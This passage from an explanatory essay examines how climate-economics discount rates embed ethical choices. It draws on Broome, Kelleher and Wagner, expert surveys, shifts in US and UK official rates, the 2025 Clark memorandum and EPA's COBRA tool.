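Broome answers that Weitzman and Nordhaus misunderstand democracy, which needs debate as well as voting. Economists cannot impose a discount rate. They can only recommend one and argue for it, so their recommendations are "inputs to the process, not the output of it". The public cannot work out the theory of discounting alone, so economists who keep ethical arguments to themselves leave it less able to decide. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, think economists can legitimately either organise the preferences people already have or set out moral arguments about what those preferences should be.

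Broome's answer works well for the Stern Review, a public report that ministers could reject and other economists attacked within weeks. It works less well when an official takes a social cost of carbon from a table and applies it to a regulation. She may never hear the argument for the discount rate behind it, so the public debate Broome has in mind doesn't take place. Market-based rates have the same problem. People who buy bonds aren't voting on climate policy, and most wouldn't expect an economist to treat their purchases as a view on the wellbeing of people in 2200.

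### Three decisions behind any description of society

Suppose an analyst accepts Weitzman's aim and sets out to describe how society discounts the future. Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, points out that the analyst first has to decide whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them into one rate. Data can't settle these questions, which Baum later also raised about AI systems. He compares the usual market method with two ways of understanding the ethical one:

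| Decision | Market rates | Ethical rates, as the view of experts | Ethical rates, as a count of everyone's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose views count? | People alive today | The experts who design the analysis | People alive today and in the future |
| How to measure them? | Behaviour in particular markets | What the experts say they favour | Assumptions about how strongly people prefer more consumption |
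| How to combine them? | One dollar, one vote | However the experts reach decisions | One unit of preference strength, one vote |

None of the three methods gives animals a say.

The last decision can change the result enormously. Suppose one person in a society has $900,000 in savings and discounts the future at 2 percent a year, while the other nine have $10,000 each and discount it at 6 percent. If every dollar counts equally, the average rate is 2.4 percent, and $1 million of goods a century from now is worth about $94,000 today. If every person counts equally, the average is 5.6 percent and the same goods are worth about $3,700. Real markets do not calculate such averages, but people who lend or borrow more have more influence on interest rates. In this example, giving everyone an equal vote raises the discount rate, so objecting to "one dollar, one vote" is not a disguised argument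 for Stern's low rate.

Economists use a similar weighting when they value lives by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Broome reports that an American life counts 35 times as much as a Bangladeshi one in the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of the social cost of carbon. Bangladeshis would pay less because they have less money and need it more, so the amount they would pay doesn't measure how much they value their lives.

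Measurement is also difficult because, as Kelleher and Wagner note, with very rare exceptions nobody can observe a market discount rate for benefits that arrive hundreds of years from now. An analyst who uses the return on bonds or shares has to assume that it also applies over those much longer periods.

Baum concludes that the two approaches are equally descriptive and prescriptive, and that analysts cannot avoid imposing their own views. This is a little too strong. Once an analyst has answered the three questions and specified a market, other people can check the resulting rate against data, which they cannot do with an argument about how much future wellbeing ought to count. An analyst can also avoid relying on personal views by following a law that specifies whose preferences to use, though legislators have then made the ethical decision instead.

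### From a model's ranking to a recommendation

Kelleher, a philosopher, and Wagner, an economist, distinguish three views that people tend to conflate under the word "prescriptive". Axiom prescriptivism is the view that reasoning, rather than observed behaviour, should settle the basic assumptions behind the welfare sum. Parameter prescriptivism is the view that moral reasoning should settle δ and η, which is what economists usually mean by the prescriptive approach. Policy prescriptivism is the view that a model's ranking of possible futures is a recommendation, like a doctor's prescription, rather than one consideration among several.

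Nordhaus rejects parameter prescriptivism. Kelleher and Wagner argue that he still needs axiom prescriptivism, because δ and η have a role only in a formula that adds up wellbeing over time. The economists Tjalling Koopmans and John Harsanyi each derived additive formulas from axioms, and real people often violate those axioms. Koopmans's axioms, for example, rule out nearly every way that consumption at one time can affect the value of consumption at another. Yet someone used to a high income may suffer more from a low one than someone who has never had much. A modeller who accepts the formula because it is reasonable, even though people do not behave that way, needs to explain why δ and η must come from behaviour.

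A defender of market rates could answer in two ways. The first is that the additive formula is only a convenient simplification. This answer is good if the model is a forecast of what markets will do, but weaker if the model is used to rank policies, because a different formula could rank them differently. The second, which Kelleher and Wagner discuss, is that moral reasoning supports leaving the parameters to the public, just as it supports democracy. They accept this as a legitimate kind of analysis, but it is a moral argument for using observed values, so a defender who relies on it can no longer claim to have avoided ethics.

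Kelleher and Wagner then apply David Hume's point that facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how they ought to be. Suppose one emissions path ranks highest in a model based on how people today trade present money for future money. The conclusion that governments should choose this path also requires the premise that governments ought to rank paths by those preferences. A model with merely observed parameters can therefore inform a recommendation but is not enough to justify one. Kelleher and Wagner allow an exception for democratic decisions, since the public's choice of a policy in a fair vote is a plausible reason to carry it out, whatever economists' models imply.

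Both sides have ignored this limit. In his 2008 book *A Question of Balance*, Nordhaus wrote that other ethical perspectives would lead to "vastly different prescriptions". He did not explore them, and still used the word "optimal" for a policy that lets the world warm by 3.4 °C by 2200. Stern's team acknowledged that their welfare sum leaves out whether outcomes come about through a fair process, yet concluded that strong action was "clearly warranted".

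The distinction also affects the objection that a δ of zero would require people to save an absurd share of their income. Kelleher and Wagner point out that this objection assumes policy prescriptivism. Parfit and others avoid it by denying that people must always bring about the best outcome, just as most people deny that a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. By the same reasoning, though, the 5 to 20 percent loss calculated by Stern's team is not enough to justify action, since other moral considerations might count against the policies needed to avoid it.

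### Three reasons that philosophers have answered

Kelleher's *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (2024) examines four reasons economists give for tying discount rates to interest rates. He thinks philosophers have correctly criticised three of them but misunderstood the other.

One of the three is that a ranking of possible futures should reflect the values of the people concerned. The economists David Anthoff, Richard Tol and Gary Yohe, for example, estimated δ and η from interest rates and growth in democratic countries. They assumed that each government had kept investing until the return on one more project equalled its discount rate. This is doubtful for governments that face debt limits and elections. Kelleher argues that even if it were true, the estimates would show what nations value and leave open what they should value. In an earlier article, *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive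 Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* (2017), Kelleher accepted such rankings on the condition that analysts say openly that the rankings reflect only the present generation's preferences.

Another argument for using market rates is opportunity cost, since money for emission cuts could earn the market return elsewhere. Kelleher, following Broome, objects that the market return leaves out effects on third parties. A factory may earn 6 percent for its owners while its emissions do damage for centuries. To find the factory's true return, an analyst has to add up damage in 2126, 2226 and 2326, which requires the discount rate the analyst wanted to get from the market. The true return isn't necessarily below 6 percent, because some investments also benefit third parties. Analysts can still compare alternative investments by listing everything each one adds to or takes from people's consumption,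 but they need another source for the discount rate.

Another argument for using market rates comes from conventional cost-benefit analysis. A policy passes the test if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. If compensation would be due in a century, discounting at the interest rate shows how much someone would have to set aside today to pay it. A US government working group used this argument in 2010 to defend market-based rates for the social cost of carbon.

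However, the test does not require anyone to pay the compensation. If a rich person gains at a poor person's expense, it does not help the poor person that the rich one could have compensated them. Economists have also known for decades that the test is technically unreliable. A policy can pass even when full compensation is impossible, and sometimes both a change and its reversal pass.

### A market that future people cannot join

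The strongest remaining reason to think that using market rates avoids an ethical choice comes from general equilibrium theory, the study of how prices and trade fit together across a whole economy. Its only standard for judging an outcome is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative would make anyone better off, in their own view, without making someone else worse off in theirs. Economists can apply this standard without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, so they don't have to decide how much a person in 2126 matters.

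Climate change makes the economy inefficient because a market is missing. Suppose that emitting a ton of carbon dioxide today will cause $55 of damage in 2126, and that the interest rate is 4 percent, compounded continuously. People in 2126 would pay up to $55 to prevent the damage, but they cannot make an offer to today's emitters. A government could make one for them by borrowing money today and leaving them the debt. Each dollar borrowed grows to about $55 of debt in a century, so the government could offer at most $1. If an emitter would give up the ton for 80 cents, both sides can gain. For example, the government could pay the emitter 90 cents, and people in 2126 would repay $49 and avoid $55 of damage.

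As in Nordhaus's fiscal experiment, people in 2126 would refuse to pay for a cut that costs $10 today, because the loan would leave them owing $546. The interest rate here is just the price of exchanging money now for money later. It is the right rate for finding trades that benefit both sides, even for someone who believes that all generations matter equally.

Governments cannot create the missing market, but in theory they can reproduce its result with a carbon tax and transfers of income between generations. The tax on each ton of emissions must equal the total that future people would pay to prevent it, discounted at the interest rates that an efficient economy would have. Those rates differ from today's because today's economy is inefficient.

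Nordhaus needs a further argument to get from one set of rates to the other. Kelleher reconstructs it using a function with the same form as the welfare sum, but with θ in place of δ and σ in place of η. θ measures how quickly people's concern for their descendants fades with distance in time, and σ how quickly they lose interest in additional consumption. Under certain assumptions about people's preferences, every efficient outcome maximises a function of this form, and different values of θ and σ identify different efficient outcomes. Nordhaus assumes today's economy maximises the same function as the efficient economy, but without any emissions cuts. The Ramsey equation then holds for today's economy, so he can choose θ and σ to match observed returns and growth. He then allows emissions cuts in the model and finds the efficient path. The carbon tax equals the damage from one more ton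 of emissions, discounted at the interest rates on that path.

Philosophers have objected for decades that a positive δ discriminates against future people. Kelleher thinks this objection doesn't apply to Nordhaus if he is working in the general equilibrium framework. In the welfare sum, δ expresses a judgement about how much later wellbeing should count. In the general equilibrium version, θ describes how much people care about their descendants, and the function only picks out one of many efficient outcomes. A modeller can use a positive θ and still believe that everyone's wellbeing matters equally.

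### What an efficient carbon price leaves open

This defence supports the conclusion that a working market in emission cuts would produce roughly the carbon price the model calculates if present people have the right to emit as much as they like, the existing distribution of wealth between generations stays in place, and today's economy and the efficient one maximise the same function. A modeller can defend this conditional conclusion without making any moral judgement about future wellbeing.

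This does not show that governments should adopt this price. Many outcomes are efficient, and the calculation starts from one assignment of rights. If future generations owned the atmosphere instead, present emitters would have to compensate them, and the price of a ton would be what future people would accept rather than what they could pay. These amounts can differ greatly, because people may refuse a large sum for something they could never have afforded to buy. Who has the right to the atmosphere is an ethical question that efficiency does not settle. Kelleher writes that Nordhaus never really defends aiming for this particular outcome, which conflicts with several philosophical theories of what generations owe each other.

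Nordhaus also leaves out the transfers. He recommends the carbon tax but not the loan that would make future people pay for the cuts, which is why the present generation loses in his results. In the example above, a tax of $1 makes the emitter give up a ton that was worth 80 cents to him. Without the loan, he is 80 cents worse off and people in 2126 are $55 better off. The tax may well be a good policy, but it can't be justified on the grounds that everyone prefers it. Someone has to judge that the gain to later people justifies the loss to the emitter.

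Without the loan, the interest rate does not rule out the $10 cut either. Unless someone instead invests money for people in 2126, the two generations exchange nothing, and the choice is between a $10 loss now and a $55 loss in a century.

It is uncertain whether Nordhaus meant his work this way. In his 2017 article, Kelleher finds some support for this reading in the fiscal experiment, where Nordhaus combines emission cuts with borrowing and says that the result must benefit later generations "by construction". Kelleher also cites a calculation by David von Below, Francis Dennig and Niko Jaakkola about the consumption path that Nordhaus's model ranks highest. That path makes early generations richer and later ones poorer than they would be without climate policy, at least into the 23rd century. Nordhaus does not recommend this redistribution along with the emission cuts, as he would have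 reason to do if he regarded the model's ranking as an ethical one.

On this reading, Stern and Nordhaus were partly answering different questions. Stern asked which future contains the most wellbeing, and Nordhaus asked what carbon price would result if generations could trade with each other. The same person could ask both and use a different discount rate for each. In a later book, Kelleher shows that the two frameworks lead to mathematically identical versions of the social cost of carbon, and argues that neither captures all the ethical considerations relevant to climate policy. But a government can charge only one price for a ton of carbon dioxide, so it still has to decide which question to base that price on.

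## Who should set the rate: expert surveys and government practice

A government that puts a price on emissions has to choose a discount rate, and most governments have asked economists which one to use. Some critics think philosophers should have a say, because the question is partly ethical. Others think elected politicians should decide, because experts have no special authority over values.

### Two surveys

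Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed economists who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000. They wrote to 627 people in 2014 and heard from 197, of whom 185 gave numbers. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers in 2016 and 2017. They found only 46 with relevant expertise. Of these, 29 replied, but just 15 gave numbers, and no question received more than 14 numerical answers.

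Respondents imagined advising an international organisation on public projects that would affect later generations. They forecast growth and the risk-free interest rate over more than a hundred years and chose values for δ and η. They also said how much weight the organisation should give to justice towards future generations and to market returns. They recommended a discount rate separately, so they did not have to follow the Ramsey equation.

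| | Economists: median | Economists: mean | Economists: range | Philosophers: median | Philosophers: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Inequality aversion (η) | 1 | 1.4 | 0 to 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Growth (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0 to 6% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
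| Weight on justice rather than market returns | 70% | 62% | 0 to 100% | 80% | 79% |

The economists disagreed widely about δ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38 percent chose 0.1 percent or less, in line with Stern, but half chose 0.5 percent or more. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the UN climate panel's claim that experts broadly agree on a value at or near zero.

Respondents agreed much more about the discount rate. For over three quarters of the economists and all but one of the 11 philosophers who answered, 2 percent fell within the range of rates they would be comfortable recommending. This makes 2 percent a good compromise, though not necessarily anyone's first choice. Only 68 percent of the economists recommended a rate between 1 and 3 percent.

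Nesje and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the discount rates economists and philosophers recommended. But with only 11 philosophers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The philosophers who were willing to name a number may also differ from those who were not.

Drupp and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the economists' sample. Because they focused on leading journals, it may under-represent researchers from developing countries. Nordhaus objected that British economists had no authority to choose a discount rate for Brazil or China, and a survey with this gap does little to address that point.

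### What the 2 percent leaves out

On average, the economists recommended a lower rate than the Ramsey equation implies. Drupp and colleagues calculated δ + ηg from each economist's own answers and got an average of 3.5 percent, 1.2 percentage points above the average recommendation. The economists' written comments help to explain the gap. Those who mentioned uncertainty recommended a rate about 0.7 points lower than the others did, and those who mentioned the growing scarcity of natural goods recommended a rate about 1 point lower. Both are standard reasons to correct the equation. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate by Gollier that uncertainty about growth alone lowers the rate by about 1 point on average across the world.

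Drupp and colleagues also asked for a rate to apply to benefits already adjusted for project risk, so the 2 percent cannot be compared directly with the 5.5 percent that Nordhaus used in 2007. An economist could accept 2 percent in the survey and still support Barrage and Nordhaus's 4.5 percent, which includes 2.5 percentage points for risk. In another survey, three quarters of 948 economists favoured adjusting the discount rate to each project's risk, according to AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics.

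The economists surveyed still disagree about ethics and markets, but mostly about how much weight each should get. Four fifths thought that both should count. Drupp and colleagues estimate that someone who gives all the weight to market returns would recommend a discount rate about 2 percentage points higher than someone who gives it all to justice.

### Agreement for different reasons

Most philosophers reached a rate near 2 percent without any pure time preference. Of those who gave a value for δ, 64 percent chose zero, compared with 25 percent of the economists. The philosophers' median η was a little higher, which roughly made up for their lower δ. Their median values give 0 + 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2 percent, and the economists' give 0.5 + 1 × 1.6, or 2.1 percent.

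Because the reasons differ, the agreement could easily break down. If growth stopped, the philosophers' discount rate would fall to zero and the economists' to 0.5 percent. If safe interest rates rose to 4 percent and stayed there while growth did not change, an economist who follows the market would switch to 4 percent, but a philosopher who arrived at 2 percent through a δ of zero would have no reason to change.

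Philosophers were also more inclined to reject the question. One wanted an η of zero for "wrongful harm to future generations", such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. With a δ of zero, this means discounting the benefits of an ordinary road or school but not climate damage, which a single rate cannot express. Another proposed replacing discount rates with an index of sustainability. Economists more often wanted to keep the framework and correct it for uncertainty, inequality or the scarcity of natural goods. Some wanted to abandon the framework, including one who would show policymakers a set of possible futures and let them choose.

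Nesje and colleagues put the answers into an updated version of DICE. Ten philosophers gave both δ and η, with medians of 0.075 percent and 1.25. With these settings, a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 costs $219, and the best policy limits warming to about 1.4 °C by 2100. The economists' medians give almost the same result, with a cost of $227.

How the answers are combined matters more than which profession gives them. No philosopher held the median pair of values. When Nesje and colleagues instead ran DICE separately for each philosopher and took the median of the ten results, the cost fell to $112 per ton of carbon dioxide and warming reached 1.8 °C. The same method gives $130 for the economists. A government following the experts would have to choose between a price above $200 and one a little over half that, and the surveys do not determine which is right.

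### Does moral theory pick out a number?

Nesje and colleagues surveyed philosophers because they are best trained in ethics. In *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, Mintz-Woo, himself a philosopher, accepts that δ and η are moral parameters and that choosing them takes moral expertise, but he denies that knowledge of moral theory supplies that expertise.

Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers derive conclusions from principles, and that principles support only a few special values. Impartiality between generations supports a δ of zero. An η of zero means maximising total consumption no matter who gets it, and an infinite η means caring only about the worst-off generation. No principle supports a δ of exactly 1 percent or an η of exactly 2. Utilitarianism, for instance, requires maximising wellbeing but does not specify how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Mintz-Woo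 worries that philosophers will favour the special values simply because those are the ones they know how to argue for.

The argument is convincing for η. Hardly anyone wants to set it to zero or infinity, and the practical dispute is about values in between. The survey of philosophers fits the argument too, since almost half the respondents declined to give any number and only one commented on η.

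The argument is less convincing for δ. Philosophers can have good reasons to think that a person's race should not affect how much their wellbeing counts, without being able to say how progressive taxes should be. Similarly, they might be right that δ should be zero and have nothing useful to say about η. Mintz-Woo replies that the two parameters deserve the same treatment because a change in one can offset a change in the other in the Ramsey equation. But they can offset each other even if we have much better arguments about one than the other.

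Mintz-Woo suggests that the relevant experts may be people who work with the models and know what happens when the parameters change. He would give more weight to their intuitions about particular values because those intuitions are better informed. It helps to know, for example, that an η of 1 combined with a very low δ can imply enormous saving rates. But the economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed are probably the closest existing group to the one he has in mind, and they still disagree on the ethical settings, with values for δ ranging from 0 to 8 percent.

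Experts can still narrow the choice, and they are clearly the right people to forecast growth and explain what a given δ implies. Philosophers can also test the assumptions behind the welfare sum, a job Mintz-Woo leaves to them. But neither group has the authority, on these grounds, to decide how much the present generation should sacrifice, and in practice governments make that decision.

### US official rates since 2003

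US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version called for discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate roughly matched what savers earned on relatively safe assets, and the higher one reflected the return on private investment. Agencies needed both because a regulation may displace either consumption or investment.

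The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces what happened next. After a federal court ruled on fuel-efficiency standards in 2008, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to include the cost of carbon dioxide in its analyses. The Obama administration set up a working group across agencies, which published the first common estimates in 2010. The following costs are per ton of carbon dioxide:

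| Year | Discount rate | Official cost of a ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3% and 7% | none |
| 2010 | 2.5% | $50 for emissions in 2030 (2007 dollars) |
| 2019 | 3% and 7% | $8 and $1, counting only damage within the US (2016 dollars) |
| 2021 | 2.5% | $89 for emissions in 2030 (2020 dollars) |
| 2023 | 1.5% to 2.5% | $380 to $140 for emissions in 2030 (2020 dollars) |
| 2025 | 3% and 7% | no common estimate |

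EPA's 2023 central estimate was about $190 for a ton emitted in 2020, using a discount rate that starts at 2 percent and declines over time.

The 2019 figures are so low because the first Trump administration, which disbanded the working group in 2017, counted only damage inside the United States and returned to the 2003 discount rates. Raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent cut the cost from $8 to $1. States can choose their own rates, and according to Nesje and colleagues, New York raised its figure from $40 to $125 per ton of carbon dioxide by using 2 percent instead of 3.

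In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two rates in Circular A-4 with 2 percent. Officials calculated this rate by averaging the yields on ten-year Treasury securities from 1993 to 2022, using inflation-protected bonds for the years when they were available (OMB, *Circular A-4 Appendix*, 2023). The official rate matched the survey results but was purely descriptive. Nesje and colleagues note that neither profession gave much support to basing the rate on markets alone.

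President Trump reversed the change soon after he returned to office in January 2025. In one executive order, he disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. In another, he told OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. In April 2025, OMB's director also replaced the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes with the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

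Going back to 3 percent is hard to defend as a more accurate reading of the market. Anyone who wants the discount rate to follow market returns should want officials to update it when those returns change, as Barrage and Nordhaus did in 2023. The argument for 7 percent is better, because economists who think that regulation mainly displaces private investment can reasonably object that a uniform 2 percent ignores the higher return on that investment.

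Officials also made the two changes differently. In 2023 they consulted expert reviewers and the public. EDGI, a group that tracks changes to federal websites, strongly opposes the new rates. Its post *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that almost ten months after the 2025 reversal, officials had consulted neither expert reviewers nor the public about it. The post adds that, according to experts, the law requires peer review of such guidance. An elected government has a good claim to choose between defensible discount rates, but that claim is stronger when the government explains its choice and lets others challenge it.

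### The memorandum of 5 May 2025

The 3 and 7 percent rates now apply to very little climate damage, because the administration has told agencies not to put a dollar value on most of it. The instructions are in a memorandum from Jeffrey Clark, who was then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, sets out a series of limits:

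1. If the law does not require an agency to consider greenhouse gas emissions, the agency should stop considering them.
2. If the law does require it, the agency should do the minimum and look only at effects within the United States, unless it has to go further.
3. If court rulings lead the agency to count tons of emissions, it "should not monetize the impacts from such emissions".
4. If an agency still has to produce a dollar value, it should follow the 2003 circular, including its discount rates.

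Clark expects the cases in the last category to be "few to none". If an appeals court rules that a law requires dollar values, agencies should ask the Department of Justice about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow the ruling in other cases.

His reason for the ban is that the uncertainties are too great. He argues that dollar figures for climate damage would mislead the public because officials would weigh them against costs that are much better known. He lists eight uncertainties, including future population, economic growth, technology and, last, "What appropriate discount rates to use".

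The discount rate is a different kind of item on this list from population growth. Everyone in 2100 will know how large the population is, but no data will show how much the wellbeing of later generations should count. A government has to decide that, and this administration had already done so when it restored 3 and 7 percent as the standard rates for regulation.

A defender of the memorandum could reply that the choice of discount rate matters far more for climate than for most rules. Goods that arrive in 20 years are worth about twice as much today at 3 percent as at 7 percent, while goods that arrive in 200 years are worth about 2,000 times as much. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warned in 2017 that the 2003 circular did not deal adequately with such long periods. This is a good argument for reporting a wide range of values or choosing a long-term rate with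 more care, but a much weaker one for reporting nothing.

### Does leaving out a damage value it at zero?

Suppose a regulation costs industry $50 million, saves $30 million in fuel and prevents a million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. If the agency leaves out the climate benefit, the regulation has a net cost of $20 million. With the benefit included, it has a net cost of $12 million at $8 a ton, the higher of the 2019 figures, and a net benefit of $170 million at $190 a ton. An official who decides by the total would reject the regulation if the climate benefit were left out, just as she would if it were valued at zero.

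Strictly speaking, she has not said that the tons are worthless, because rejecting the regulation makes sense for any value below $20 per ton, the switching value in this example. She could also consider the tons separately and approve the regulation despite the negative total. Tarsney's proposal to report each kind of harm separately works this way. So she can leave a harm out of the sum and still take it seriously, as long as something else in the decision gives it weight.

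Clark instructs agencies to avoid putting dollar values on emissions and to keep any other consideration of them to the legal minimum. Where the law requires none, agencies that follow these instructions ignore emissions, which has the same effect on the decision as valuing them at zero. Agencies still put dollar values on the costs to industry.

Uncertainty alone would justify a value near zero only if climate damage could well be negligible. The official US estimates since 2010 are all positive, ranging from $1 to $380 per ton of carbon dioxide. The evidence that greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet is overwhelming. Clark's list begins with doubt about whether emissions are changing the climate at all, which might justify a very low value if that doubt were reasonable.

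EPA has since applied similar reasoning to air pollution that harms people much sooner. In January 2026 it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). The 2024 proposal for new power plant turbines included an estimate of up to $670 million in long-term health benefits, but the final rule included no such estimate, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. EPA said its earlier method gave the public "a false sense of precision".

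Precision matters less when benefits greatly exceed costs. Newsday reports that the EPA under President Biden expected up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent on reducing fine particles. Even a tenth of that would be well above the cost. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was developing a more precise method and looked forward to putting a number on the benefits again, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). Any rules the agency completes before then will not include that number.

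### A default that outlived the policy

EPA also distributes free software, COBRA, that values the same health benefits. A user enters a change in emissions, such as the reduction from closing a coal plant. COBRA estimates how the air changes in each county, how many deaths, heart attacks and other illnesses this prevents, and the dollar value of preventing them. It needs a discount rate because it assumes the effects on adult deaths and non-fatal heart attacks occur over 20 years.

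In April 2024, EPA set COBRA's default discount rate to 2 percent, in line with the 2023 circular, though users could enter another rate. After the government restored the 2003 circular, EPA left the default at 2 percent but revised the tool's question-and-answer page on 30 September 2025. EDGI documented that EPA added instructions for staff to use 7 and 3 percent instead of the default and removed the link to the 2023 guidance.

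COBRA's default discount rate apparently remained at 2 percent well into 2026. EPA's *COBRA Revision History* lists two later desktop versions, from June 2024 and March 2025, and neither changed the rate. The March 2025 version was still the current download on 17 February 2026, according to EPA's *Download COBRA*. EPA was still offering COBRA in June 2026, five months after it had stopped putting dollar values on these health benefits in its own rules.

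The effect of the default rate depends on when the benefits arrive. Preventing $1 million of harm a year for 20 years would be worth $16.4 million today at 2 percent, $14.9 million at 3 percent and $10.6 million at 7 percent. A user who keeps the 2 percent default therefore gets a result about 54 percent higher than one who enters 7 percent.

A larger gap between rates can reverse a decision. Iowa State University's *What are the implications of changing the discount rate for benefits analysis*, written in response to the COBRA change, gives the example of a policy that costs $5 million now and brings $10 million in benefits after 20 years. Those benefits are worth $6.7 million today at 2 percent, $5.5 million at 3 percent and $2.6 million at 7 percent, so the policy passes at the two lower rates and fails at the highest. An analyst who follows the new instructions will therefore get both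 a pass and a fail, and will have to choose one or report both.

Many people outside EPA use COBRA, including state agencies, companies and researchers. Users who keep the default discount rate follow a policy that the federal government has revoked, while those who follow the new text apply the 2003 rates. Both groups can do so without considering how much later benefits should count, and so could an AI system that ran COBRA with its default settings.

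### The UK rate and its review

The UK Treasury shows how it builds its discount rate from δ, η and g. Its guidance on assessing public projects, the Green Book, sets the rate at 3.5 percent after inflation. According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the formula is the Ramsey equation with an extra term:

r = δ + ηg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

L is an allowance for risk. It must cover more than human extinction, because an extinction risk of 1 percent a year would mean a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century. Together, δ and L come to 1.5 percent, the same as Nordhaus's δ in 2007 and far above the 0.1 percent that Stern used for both purposes. The Treasury's δ and η match the economists' median answers in the survey. Its rate is higher than their 2 percent mainly because of L, and partly because the Treasury expects faster growth.

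The Treasury lowers the rate to 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that. Since 2018 it has limited calculations to 125 years. Under this schedule, £1 million of benefits in 100 years is worth about £51,000 today, equivalent to discounting at a constant 3 percent. At the 3 and 7 percent rates in the 2003 US circular, $1 million of benefits in 100 years would be worth $52,000 and $1,150 respectively. At the 2 percent rate in the 2023 version, it would be worth $138,000.

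The UK moved away from market returns before the Stern Review appeared. Until 2003, the Treasury discounted public projects at the return the money would have earned in the private sector, an approach close to the one Nordhaus argues for. It then switched to a rate meant to reflect how society values the present relative to the future.

In 2025, during a wider review of the Green Book, several organisations complained that the discount rate "unfairly undermines" projects whose benefits arrive far in the future, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*. The Treasury asked the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, who had both helped run the surveys of economists and philosophers, to lead an independent review of the rate. Some responses to this review favoured keeping the basic approach. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review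 of discounting in the Green Book*, for example, opposed a return to rates based on the opportunity cost of capital.

Freeman and Groom completed their technical work in June 2026. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), they stress that their views are their own and not Treasury policy. The official rate was still 3.5 percent when the Treasury published their findings, and ministers decide whether to change it.

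## How to recognise a hidden value choice in a model

A value choice in a model is a setting on which two people who agree on all the facts could still reasonably differ. It is hidden if those who rely on the result do not recognise it as a value choice. Governments argue about the discount rate partly because they know it involves ethics, but some of the many other settings in climate-economy models also involve ethics, even if they look technical.

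### Two questions to ask of any setting

A setting involves a value choice if two reasonable people who agreed on every relevant fact, including facts that nobody knows yet, could still want to set it differently. It also helps to ask what observation would show that the setting is wrong.

Including the unknown facts matters because people also disagree when evidence is thin. Enough observation would eventually settle economists' disagreements about how much the planet will warm, but it might not settle their disagreements about δ.

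| Setting | Could people who agree on the facts still differ? | What observation would correct it? | Kind of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | Yes, about how much later wellbeing counts | None, except for any allowance for extinction | Ethical |
| Growth (g) | Hardly, once they agree on what counts as consumption | Actual growth | Forecast |
| Inequality aversion (η) | Yes, about how much inequality matters | Evidence on how income affects wellbeing, for part of it | Mixed |
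| Damage function | Yes, about how to value a death or an extinct species | Harvests, flood losses and death rates, for part of it | Mixed |
| Time horizon | Yes, about whether to ignore people who live after the last year | None, though poor forecasts can be a reason to stop | Mostly ethical |

Checking only whether an observation could correct a parameter can miss a value choice. An economist who takes δ from bond yields will revise it when yields change, so δ may look like a fact, but the decision to rely on yields is still ethical. Heal adds that the discount rate equals the return on capital only under strong assumptions, including perfect foresight and no market failures. Unpriced emissions are probably the largest market failure in history.

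Growth is the clearest case of a forecast, but an analyst still has to decide what to measure. Heal reports the economist Karl-Göran Mäler's point that past growth looks faster than it was because the accounts leave out the depletion of forests, soils and other natural capital. Correcting the accounts would lower the growth rate, g, and therefore the discount rate.

The time horizon can look like a mere computing limit. Heal describes a calculation in which climate change starts in 50 years and then costs an expected 3.75 percent of income every year. It finds the share of income worth spending each year until then to prevent this, counting benefits for 1,000 years. Income doesn't grow in the example, so the discount rate equals δ. If people are neutral towards risk, repeating the calculation with shorter horizons gives:

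| Last year counted | Worth spending at a 1% discount rate | Worth spending at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% of income | 0.29% of income |
| 200 | 4.5% of income | 0.31% of income |
| 1,000 | 5.7% of income | 0.31% of income |

At 5 percent the horizon hardly matters, because discounting removes most of the distant benefits. At 1 percent, stopping after 100 years cuts justified spending by 60 percent. An analyst who sets a low δ out of concern for later generations can therefore undo much of its effect by keeping a short default horizon.

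### Three attitudes in one number

η is harder to classify because it combines three attitudes. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, surveyed more than 3,000 people about risk, inequality today and inequality over time, and found that their answers were only weakly correlated. Someone who pays a lot for insurance may not want much redistribution, and someone who favours redistribution today may not mind if later generations are richer.

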